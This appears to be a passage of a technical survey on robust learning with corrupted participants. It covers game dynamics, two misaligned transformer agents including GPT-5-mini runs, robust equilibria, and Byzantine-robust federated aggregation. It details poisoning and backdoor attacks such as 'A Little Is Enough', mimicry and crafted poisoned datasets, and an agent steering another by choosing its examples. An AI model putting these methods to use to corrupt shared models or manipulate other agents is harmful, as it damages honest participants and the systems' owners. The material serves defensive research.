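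More generally, MD-SCB tuned to converge at rate α withstands any falsification that grows more slowly than T^(1 − α), while the attack succeeds with falsification of order T^(1 − 2α/3). At α = 1/4 the exponents are 0.75 and 0.83. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens between these two growth rates. The gap may be an artifact of their proof. The falsification in each round is at most a constant times the distance from the new equilibrium, and the mean distance cannot exceed the root mean square distance, which shrinks as t^(−α). The total over T rounds is therefore at most of order T^(1 − α), which is where the defence's guarantee ends.

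Other work measures corruption by how far players stray from the prescribed algorithm. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium if the total deviation stays finite however long the game lasts. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) gives an algorithm for two players with opposed interests that does not need to know the total deviation in advance. A player's regret, the payoff it loses compared with its best fixed strategy, grows only with the square root of that deviation. Low regret limits this loss but does not determine which strategies the players settle on.

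### Two agents with different targets

A group can also settle in the wrong place when nobody's data are false. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, study two simplified transformers, W and U, that take turns to revise a shared list of numbers. Each has learned to take a gradient-descent step on a linear regression problem given in its prompt. W's problem has the solution w\* and U's has u\*. With step size η, their updates are

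w_{t+1} = u_t − ηS_W(u_t − w\*)

u_{t+1} = w_{t+1} − ηS_U(w_{t+1} − u\*).

The matrices S_W and S_U describe how strongly the examples in each prompt pull in each direction. If the steps are small enough and both matrices pull in every direction, there is exactly one fixed point. Write Δ = u\* − w\* for the disagreement. As η approaches zero, the leftover errors approach

w − w\* = (S_W + S_U)⁻¹S_UΔ and u − u\* = −(S_W + S_U)⁻¹S_WΔ.

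Each agent's error is therefore largest in the directions where the other's examples pull harder. For example, if the agents share a single number, and W pulls it toward 0 with strength 1 while U pulls it toward 10 with strength 3, they settle at 7.5. That is 7.5 from W's target and 2.5 from U's. With a step size of 0.1, the number alternates between about 7.3 after W's turn and 8.1 after U's. Cosentino and colleagues write that the two errors are equal whenever each agent's examples pull equally in all directions, but their formula also requires the two agents to pull equally hard.

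An agent that can choose its examples can do better than this compromise. If U raises its strength to 1/η, which is 10 here, each of its steps reaches its target, so U in effect becomes a stubborn member. The number is then exactly 10 after each of U's turns and 9 after each of W's. With longer lists, U needs this strength only in the direction S_WΔ, in which W would pull the list away from u\*. U must know W's examples and target to find that direction.

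U can also use the same access to help. If U knows W's step size and the strength of its examples, it can work out from W's last move how far W is from its target, then choose a next step that takes the list straight there.

In simulations of the attack, averaged over 100 runs, U's error fell almost to zero while W's levelled off well above zero. This happened with both the small trained transformers and GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model. GPT-5-mini's prompt contained the data and the formula for the gradient, so these runs mainly test whether it can do the specified arithmetic. Cosentino and colleagues say that their results do not directly explain how language models collaborate on open-ended reasoning, writing or coding. But their model does show that two competent agents with fixed, different targets can settle at a point that neither wants.

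### Equilibria that tolerate colluders and arbitrary players

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action, but a player can still lose when another player's goals change. If the attacker reverses the shift in the two-firm example, firm 1 settles at 4.4 units and firm 2 at 3.8. Firm 1's true profit rises to 16.72, while firm 2's falls to 14.44 even though it still plays its best response. Firm 2 would lose the same amount without an attacker if firm 1 simply valued high output for its own sake.

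Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define a stronger equilibrium for groups that contain such players. It combines two requirements:

- **k-resilience:** no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain, even if the whole coalition deviates together.
- **t-immunity:** no player who keeps to the equilibrium loses anything, whatever up to t others do.

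A (k,t)-robust equilibrium also requires that no coalition of k players can gain by deviating, whatever the t arbitrary players do. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0. The arbitrary players may be malicious or faulty, or they may have goals that the designer didn't expect. Abraham and colleagues give the example of file-sharing networks, where sharing seems to burden users without benefiting them, yet some people share a great deal.

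Halpern illustrates the difference with n people at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, because nobody can get more than 2, but a single departure leaves everyone who stays with 0. Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium. It gives each person 1 whatever the others do, and nobody gains by staying as long as at least one other person leaves. It is (k,t)-robust whenever k + t is less than n, so in this game the robust equilibrium gives each player half of the best payoff.

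If players may randomise, every game with finitely many actions has a Nash equilibrium, which is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with k = 1 and t = 0. Halpern notes that for any other k and t, a (k,t)-robust equilibrium need not exist. Whether one exists depends on the payoffs, and adding honest players does not always help. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) therefore includes a weaker form of immunity, in which the arbitrary players may reduce the payoff of each remaining player by up to a fixed amount r.

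Designers who can choose the rules of the game have more options. Abraham and colleagues, for example, analyse secret sharing, in which n players hold pieces of a secret and need some minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. A player who wants to be the only one to learn the secret may collect the others' pieces and withhold its own. To deter this, a trusted mediator deals new pieces in every round, which encode the real secret with probability α and a recognisable dummy otherwise. The players then exchange pieces, and if anyone withholds one, the exchange ends for good.

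Suppose that learning the secret alone is worth 4 to a player, learning it along with everyone else is worth 1, and never learning it is worth 0. Withholding is worth at most 4α on average, so a player does no better by withholding if α is at most 1/4. If all n pieces are necessary, this deters coalitions of up to n − 1 players, but a single player who stays silent for reasons of its own prevents everyone from learning the secret. Tolerating such players requires spare pieces, and therefore more honest members.

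The players can often replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, work out how many players this takes if a (k,t)-robust equilibrium exists with a mediator:

| What the players have | Players needed | Minimum for k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels between every pair | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
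| Also known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Private channels and broadcast | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Private channels and cryptography | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Also a trusted directory of public keys | n > k + t | 3 |

In the last three rows, the players reproduce the equilibrium only approximately, and a deviator may gain a small amount. With k = 0, the first row becomes n > 3t, the limit for the Byzantine generals problem. The proofs of several of these limits use versions of that problem. Below a limit, the players in some games cannot reproduce an equilibrium with a mediator by themselves, although in other games they still can.

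A more recent approach limits how far the other players may deviate from their expected strategies, rather than how many may deviate. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff when the others' strategies may lie anywhere within distance ε of the expected ones. When ε = 0, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and with no limit on ε, each player prepares for any behaviour. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) extends the idea to systems that players steer over time, and lets each player guard more heavily against opponents it considers less reliable.

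## Federated training through a server with corrupted clients

In federated learning, clients train one model together by sending updates to a server while keeping their data. The clients may be millions of phones, as with Google's Gboard keyboard, or a few banks or hospitals. Honest clients share the goal of a model with a low average loss on their data. The server sends the same model to everyone, so a corrupted client can affect honest clients only by changing what the server computes.

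Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe one round of the standard method, federated averaging:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each sends back its update, the difference between its trained model and the one it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average, scaled by a learning rate, to the model.

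Most of the theory covers a simpler version in which each client sends the gradient of its loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The server then moves the model a small step against the average gradient. The collective fixed point is a model at which the honest gradients average to zero.

Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth sends −100. The mean of all five is −19.16, so the server raises the parameter a lot when it should lower it slightly.

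The fifth client can also choose the average exactly, for example by sending −254.2 to make it −50. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that this works for any number of parameters and any fixed weights, as long as the corrupted client's weight is not zero.

### Rules that resist outliers

The simplest robust aggregation rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, which is 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops −100 and 1.2, and the remaining three values average 1.0. Both results are 0.05 from the honest mean.

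Combining each coordinate separately can produce a result that resembles no client's gradient. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the model doesn't change. The geometric median avoids this by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, here (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The strength of an outlier's pull on this point doesn't depend on how far away the outlier is. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

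Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule that picks one client's gradient and discards the others. They first considered picking the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, but two corrupted clients can defeat this rule. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and two corrupted ones send 100 and 17.58. The server picks 17.58 because it is the average of all seven numbers, and the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances.

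Their solution, Krum, ignores distant gradients. It takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, and it has three steps:

1. For each gradient, the server finds the n − f − 2 others that are closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours to get the gradient's score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score.

With seven clients and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours. The gradient 17.58 scores about 805, while the best honest ones score 0.06.

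For n clients of whom f are corrupted, Krum's original guarantee requires that n be greater than 2f + 2 and that the honest gradients not be too noisy. With 51 clients, 12 of them corrupted, the true gradient must be more than 23 times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate. The gradient shrinks to zero as training approaches a minimum, so the guarantee stops applying before training reaches it.

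Krum also wastes most of the honest clients' work because it discards all but one gradient. When Shejwalkar and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,000 clients whose data differed, it reached 86.6% accuracy with plain averaging and 46.9% with Krum. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the gradients with the lowest scores, reached 86.2%. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues present what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of a nearly identical rule under an older criterion.

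### How much error a rule lets through

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure that allows comparisons between these rules. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ_{i in S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The squared error is therefore at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors. In the five-client example, the median has a squared error of 0.0025 and the honest variance is 0.0125, a ratio of 0.2.

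The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality must hold for every S, and this limits how small κ can be for any rule. Suppose one of five clients is corrupted, four send 1 and the fifth sends −100. If the fifth is corrupted, the honest variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 1. If one of the other four is corrupted instead, the honest average is −24.25, so returning 1 gives a squared error of about 638, a third of the honest variance of about 1,913. In general, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

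The table applies the best bounds from Allouah and colleagues, Bareilles and colleagues, and Wang, Sheng and colleagues (*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, 2026) to 50 clients, 5 of them corrupted.

| Rule | What the server uses | Proven κ |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Average of the middle 40 values of each parameter | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum | Average of the 45 gradients with the lowest scores | 2.6 |
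| Coordinate-wise median | Middle value of each parameter | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | Point with the smallest total distance | 5.1 |
| Krum | The gradient with the lowest score | 6.6 |
| Limit for any rule | – | 0.125 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a rule may do much better than its κ against a particular attack. But for the two medians and Krum, κ cannot approach zero even when very few clients are corrupted. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the clients' average approaches it as their number grows. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, so their squared error is as large as the variance.

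The same problem arises in training. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on data in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to another, and so on. All 16 clients were honest and drew from the same mixture. With the two medians or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, because these rules treated gradients from the rarer classes as outliers.

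An error in the aggregate leads to a displacement of the trained model. Suppose the honest clients' average loss is ½μ(x − x\*)², where x\* is the honest fixed point and μ is the curvature. The average honest gradient is μ(x − x\*). If the server's aggregate is off by a_t in round t, a step of size γ gives

x_{t+1} − x\* = (1 − γμ)(x_t − x\*) − γa_t.

For small steps, this is a contraction with c = 1 − γμ and a push of at most e = γε per round, where ε is the largest aggregation error and μ is the curvature. The bound e/(1 − c) on the displacement is then ε/μ. If the aggregation rule is (f, κ)-robust and the variance among honest clients is at most V, the displacement is at most √(κV)/μ.

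In the five-client example, let the honest gradients be x + 0.9, x + 1.0, x + 1.1 and x + 1.2. The curvature is then 1, and setting x = 0 gives the earlier numbers. The honest clients alone settle at x = −1.05. If the fifth client always sends −100, plain averaging settles at x = 23.95, a displacement of 25 from the honest fixed point. The median settles at x = −1.0, a displacement of 0.05.

Neural networks have no single x\*, so the guarantees for them are weaker. Allouah and colleagues show that after T rounds of robust gradient descent, the server can pick a model at which the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T, where G² bounds how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The honest clients' loss is therefore nearly flat at this model, but the model may be far from the one they would have reached without the corrupted clients.

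### Hiding among the honest updates

Clients usually compute gradients on small random batches of data, so even honest gradients vary. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that hides within this variation. The attacker sees only the corrupted clients' data. It estimates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from the updates these clients would send if they were honest. All the corrupted clients then send the same update, which differs from the mean by z standard deviations in every parameter.

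The attacker chooses z so that the corrupted clients control the median. If 24 of 50 clients are corrupted, they need two honest clients further above the mean than themselves to complete a majority. Two is 4% of 50, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75. This calculation treats all 50 clients as honest. Among the 26 honest clients, two or more lie that far out only about 28% of the time. The mistake barely weakens the attack, because with 24 corrupted values near the top, the median is still among the highest honest values.

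The attack also works against Krum. If the noise in each of d parameters is independent with variance σ², two honest updates are a squared distance of about 2dσ² apart. An update shifted from the honest mean by one standard deviation in every parameter is also about 2dσ² from each honest update. But the corrupted updates are identical, so the distances between them are zero, which gives them the lowest scores.

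Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small networks, the larger of which had about a million parameters. Without an attack, this network correctly classified 59.6% of a standard set of colour images. When they corrupted a fifth of the 51 clients and set z to 1, accuracy fell by 28% of its value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 66% under Krum and 52% under Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them.

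Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, while the robust rules produced results closer to the corrupted cluster. A server cannot rely on plain averaging, since one corrupted client could skew the average by sending an enormous update. Baruch and colleagues also used the method to plant backdoors, hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs the attacker chooses.

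### Using earlier rounds

A small deliberate shift looks like noise in a single round, but if its direction stays constant, it adds up over many rounds while noise cancels out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a method cannot fully recover from such attacks if it ignores which client sent which gradient in earlier rounds, as all the rules in the table do. For a loss with curvature μ, a corrupted fraction δ and gradient noise of variance σ², the final loss can stay above the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long training lasts.

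The remedy is for each client to average its own gradients over time before sending them. With momentum β, client i sends

m_i(t) = (1 − β) g_i(t) + β m_i(t − 1),

where g_i(t) is its latest gradient. At β = 0.9, the noise in m_i settles at about 0.23 times the standard deviation of a single gradient. A constant shift of one standard deviation does not shrink, so it is now more than four standard deviations from the honest mean and stands out. To stay hidden, the attacker has to reduce its shift by the same factor as the noise.

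Momentum works only if the server can follow the same clients from round to round. If a different set of clients can be corrupted in each round, the lower bound applies to every method. Momentum also works better in a data centre, where every machine takes part in each round, than in a network of phones, because a phone selected once in hundreds of rounds has no recent gradients to average.

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centered clipping, which uses the previous round's aggregate v as a reference point. The server computes

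v + (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖).

The server leaves updates within a distance τ of v unchanged and shortens larger differences from v to length τ, so no client can move the result by more than τ/n. In the example, let v = 1.0 and τ = 0.2. The honest differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and clipping shortens the corrupted one from −101 to −0.2. The five differences then add up to zero, so the result is 1.0. If τ is large enough, clipping keeps the gradients from rare classes that the medians discard. The imbalance did not affect clipping in the test with unbalanced digits.

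In experiments with 25 clients, 5 of them corrupted, momentum generally improved every rule tested. Momentum combined with clipping performed almost as well as training without an attack, even against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

Wang and colleagues later proved that clipping has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible. For 5 corrupted clients out of 50, its κ is 1.0. This assumes an ideal τ, which depends on the honest average and variance, which the server doesn't know. Wang and colleagues also point out that a clipped outlier still shifts the result. In the example, the result stays at 1.0 instead of the honest mean of 1.05, however often the server repeats the step. Their alternative ignores updates further than τ from the reference point, and with the same τ it converges to 1.05.

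Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analyse training with any (f, κ)-robust rule, with and without momentum. In the simplest case, where the differences between honest clients' true gradients have a fixed limit G², the average squared length of the honest gradient falls to a floor of order

- κσ² + κG² without momentum;
- κG² with momentum.

Momentum therefore removes the part of the error that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from differences in the honest clients' data, which the next section covers. If all honest clients draw on the same data, G is zero and so is the floor. Both versions approach their floors at the same 1/√T rate.

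Ruan and colleagues also prove that no guarantee can improve on these floors when only a rule's κ is known. Their proof constructs an unfavourable rule for each κ, so a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may still do better. In their experiments with 17 clients, 4 of them corrupted, momentum improved results against all three attacks they tried, but the results were still worse than training on honest clients alone.

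Corruption also slows training down. In the analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ. With 1,000 clients, this sum is 0.001 if none are corrupted and 0.101 if 10% are, so training takes about 100 times as many rounds, ignoring constant factors. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods based on robust aggregation cannot avoid a slowdown of this kind. Part of the slowdown is proportional to δ, and adding more clients does not reduce that part.

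### How many clients an attacker can corrupt

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most of this research addresses attacks that will not happen. The studies of attacks and defences they reviewed typically assumed 50 to 100 clients, of whom 20% to 50% were corrupted. Gboard has about a billion installations, so corrupting 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones.

An attacker who wants to send arbitrary updates has to break into each device. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25 and consider 0.01% of clients a realistic upper limit for such an attack. For Gboard, this would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million excluding engineers' pay. Their limit for attackers who only tamper with data is 0.1%. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation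 rule would help.

They tested attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, using three datasets and 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients. The server selected 25 to 50 clients per round. They report that even plain averaging reaches high accuracy at the realistic limits. In their summary, tampering with data lowered its accuracy by up to 2 percentage points and arbitrary updates lowered it by 4 to 10, although a later section gives different figures for one dataset.

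This evidence for plain averaging is weaker than it looks. A loss of 10 points is substantial, since Shejwalkar and colleagues call even a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial system. They also score each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. One arbitrary update can destroy a model trained by plain averaging, so the best round may have come before any corrupted client took part. The server benefits from that round only if it keeps earlier versions of the model and can tell which one is best.

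The protection also depends on selecting few clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are corrupted and the server selects 50 at a time, at least one corrupted client takes part in about one round in 200. If the server selects 5,000 at a time, which Shejwalkar and colleagues say production systems can do, at least one takes part in about 39% of rounds.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. Norm bounding shortens any update longer than a fixed length and then averages all the updates, which takes hardly more computation on the server than plain averaging. When 1% of clients were corrupted, which is 100 times the limit they consider realistic for arbitrary updates, it kept the loss of accuracy below 1 point on all three datasets. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did about as well but need much more computation. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients corrupted, however, accuracy fell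 by up to 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two. This fits the theory, since an attacker can keep sending updates of the permitted length in the same direction.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, reply that corrupted clients can be cheap. On an open platform, an attacker can create accounts instead of buying phones, and Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Companies, activists and politicians also have reasons to influence what a recommendation system promotes. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider keeps fake accounts out, and say that a provider that can't should fix this before using federated learning.

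The two sides largely have different systems in mind. The low fractions of corrupted clients are plausible for phones whose hardware and software the provider can verify, but much less plausible for services that anyone can join. The price of a phone also matters only for deliberate attacks, because a faulty software release could corrupt every phone of one model at once without anyone having to buy them.

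### Poisoned data and arbitrary updates

The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a client that can send the server any update can do whatever a client with poisoned data can. But data poisoning is easier to carry out and harder to detect, because the client can show its dataset and prove that it followed the training procedure exactly.

Corrupted clients that can only poison their data may not do as much harm as those that write their own updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that some updates cannot come from any data. For example, if part of a model computes the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1. A client that writes its own update can send any value instead. In the convex setting of Boudou and colleagues, corrupted clients increased the model's sensitivity less when they could only poison their data.

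Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that gradient attacks and data poisoning can reach the same end points. In their setting, each user n has a personal model θ_n, and the server maintains a global model ρ. Training minimises the users' losses plus a penalty for the distance between each θ_n and ρ. The losses must be convex, and any user who supplies enough honest data must end up with the personal model they want. Under these conditions, an attacker whose gradients converge can bring the global model to a given target if and only if poisoned datasets can bring it arbitrarily close to that target.

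The attacker chooses a target for the global model and then works out what data will produce it. Suppose the penalty is λ(ρ − θ_n)², so that the global model is the average of the personal ones. Four honest users have enough data to keep their one-parameter models at 1, and the attacker wants the global model to be 5. It needs a personal model of 21, since (4 × 1 + 21)/5 = 5. It generates random inputs, labels them as a model with parameter 21 would, and adds examples until training gives it that model. It then follows the training procedure faithfully.

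The theorem does not cover attackers who keep changing their gradients to stop training from settling, and its convexity condition excludes neural networks. Bareilles and colleagues cite *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) as further support for a link between gradient attacks and data poisoning. They note that data poisoning also threatens models trained on a single machine.

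The attacker must also be able to supply as much data as the construction requires. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against data poisoning. Such a limit may not always be enough, since Farhadkhani and colleagues needed very little data for a damaging attack in their experiments. They recommend replacing the squared-distance penalty with what is essentially the distance itself, which limits the length of the gradient any user can contribute. With this change, the global model in the example becomes the median of the five personal models and stays at 1, whether the attacker reaches 21 through poisoned data or reports it directly.

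## Federated training when honest clients have different data

The error floor that remains with momentum comes from heterogeneity, meaning differences between honest clients' data. In general, no method that relies only on the clients' messages can remove this floor, because two different honest groups can produce the same messages.

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and two of them are corrupted. Each client's loss is ½(x − a)², where a is the value that best fits its data. Eight clients report a = 0 and two report a = 1. If the two reporting 1 are corrupted, the mean of the honest clients' values is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are corrupted, six honest clients have a = 0 and two have a = 1, so the honest mean is 0.25.

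The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer. The two honest means are 0.25 apart, so any answer is at least 0.125 from one of them. Picking the answer at random does no better, because the average error is still at least 0.125 in one of the cases. More data and more rounds don't help either, because the example contains no noise.

### The size of the unavoidable error

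Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this argument into a general bound. They measure heterogeneity by the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, and assume that it never exceeds G² for any model. They construct an example in which a fraction δ of the clients have the loss ½μx² − (G/√δ)x and the rest have ½μx². The best model is x = G√δ/μ if everyone is honest, and x = 0 if the first group is corrupted. In at least one of these cases, the displacement is therefore at least G√δ/(2μ) and the squared length of the honest gradient is at least δG²/4, however long training lasts.

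Many simple problems have no such limit G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from linear regression in which one client's gradient is x and the other's is always 0. Each gradient is x/2 away from the mean, a distance that grows without limit as x does. They therefore use a broader measure, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. It requires that for every model x,

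(1/(n − f)) Σ_{i honest} ‖g_i(x) − ḡ(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ(x)‖²,

where g_i is the gradient of client i's loss and ḡ is the honest average. At the honest fixed point ḡ is zero, so G limits the disagreement that remains there. B limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away, and it is large when the clients' losses curve by very different amounts. For quadratic losses with one parameter and a shared minimum, B is the standard deviation of the curvatures divided by their mean. The two clients in the regression example have curvatures 1 and 0, so B is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and G is 0.

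Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any accuracy unless f/n is below

1/(2 + B²).

This breakdown point is 1/2 for B = 0, 1/3 for B = 1 and 1/11 for B = 3. Below it, if the honest clients' average loss has curvature of at least μ, the worst-case excess loss is at least

(1/(8μ)) · G² f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

In the ten-client example, μ is 1, B is 0, and G² is 0.1875, the honest variance in the second case. The formula gives 0.0078, which is exactly the excess loss of a model 0.125 from the optimum.

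The example of nine people choosing a meeting place on a road shows why liars can defeat every method when they make up a third of the group. Three people want kilometre 0, three want kilometre 100 and three don't mind. If three are lying, they could be either group with a preference, and the answers of the indifferent three don't help tell which. Any choice is therefore at least 50 kilometres off in one of the two cases, and this error grows with the length of the road. In both cases, the honest group has three people whose losses have curvature 1 and three whose losses have curvature 0, so B is 1 and the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), is 1/3. More generally, with f people on each side and the rest of the n people indifferent, B² is n/f − 2, so f/n is exactly 1/(2 + B²).

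Robust gradient descent has a matching guarantee if κB² < 1, where κ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient. If κ equals its lower bound, f/(n − 2f), this condition becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). But Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that attains this bound, so the methods they could analyse may fail at a smaller f/n.

In one of their experiments, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and the corrupted clients sent reversed gradients. Training failed under all four robust rules they tried once more than a quarter of the clients were corrupted. This would fit a B² of 2. It is weaker evidence for a limit on all methods, because those four rules may account for part of the gap between a quarter and one half.

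### Copying an honest client

An attacker can exploit differences in honest clients' data without sending updates that look false. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all corrupted clients copy one honest client's update in every round. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content because they are identical to an honest update.

Suppose four honest clients report 0 and three report 1, so the median is 0. If two corrupted clients copy one of the 1s, there are five 1s and four 0s, and the median changes to 1. The mean rises only from 0.43 to 0.56.

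The attacker watches the honest updates for about one pass through the training data to find the direction in which they differ most, then copies the client furthest along that direction. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 clients, 5 of them corrupted. When all clients had the same mixture of digits, every rule stayed above 90% accuracy. When the honest clients had different digits, accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with the geometric median, while plain averaging still reached 93% and centered clipping 92%.

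Later tests give different results on how damaging the attack is. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that mimicry was often the most damaging of five attacks, with or without the two defences described next. Its version copies the honest outlier with the most honest neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, reports that the geometric median kept 97% accuracy under mimicry but only 58% when corrupted clients reversed their gradients. The papers use different set-ups and choose which client to copy in different ways, so a defence that withstands one version of the attack may not withstand another.

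### Mixing updates before combining them

Robust rules do badly here because they rely on a typical update, and there may not be one when clients differ greatly. Two defences make the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule.

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, works as follows:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each.
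3. It averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages.

In the earlier example, honest clients each send 1 or −1, and the median misses the mean of 0. If the values are first averaged in random pairs, about half of the averages are 0, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are −1, so the median of the averages is almost always 0. In general, averaging in buckets of size s reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s.

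However, one corrupted client spoils its whole bucket. If ten clients form five pairs, two corrupted clients can spoil two pairs, so the corrupted fraction rises from 20% of clients to 40% of pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that pairing lowers a rule's breakdown point from 1/2 to 1/4 in the worst case. A server that expects few corrupted clients can use larger buckets, but pairs were usually enough in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments. Under the mimic attack, pairing raised the geometric median's accuracy from 79% to 91%, but Krum reached only 53%.

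Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids the random shuffle:

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with their average.
3. It applies the robust rule to the n averages.

The five clients from the previous section sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −100. With f = 1, each average covers four updates. Every honest update becomes 1.05, the honest mean, while −100 becomes −24.25. Mixing therefore moves the median from 1.0 to 1.05. It cannot resolve the ten-client example, though. The eight 0s stay at 0, the two 1s become 0.25, and the median is still 0 in both cases.

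Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8(κ + 1) f/(n − f).

With 5 corrupted clients out of 500, this lowers the proven bound on Krum's κ from about 6 to 0.6. With 5 out of 50, the new bound is almost 7, slightly worse than the bound for Krum alone. Wang and colleagues calculate that the new bound improves on the original only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than 1/9.

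When B is zero, the guarantee for mixing holds for any number of corrupted clients f below n/2, so mixing doesn't reduce the tolerated fraction as bucketing does. When B is 1, however, robust gradient descent needs κ to be below 1. The bound on κ for mixing can fall below 1 only if fewer than a ninth of the clients are corrupted, while the limit for all methods is a third.

In practice, mixing helps at higher fractions of corrupted clients than this. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, 4 of them corrupted, on very uneven data. The table gives the accuracy in percent under the most damaging of five attacks. Without corrupted clients, accuracy was 98%.

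| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

The test is hard for bucketing because, with clients grouped in pairs, four corrupted clients can spoil four of the nine buckets, almost half. The scores are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they may overstate how well every method performs. The best combination still loses about 20 points, so it is far from solving the problem.

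### Results from 2025 and 2026

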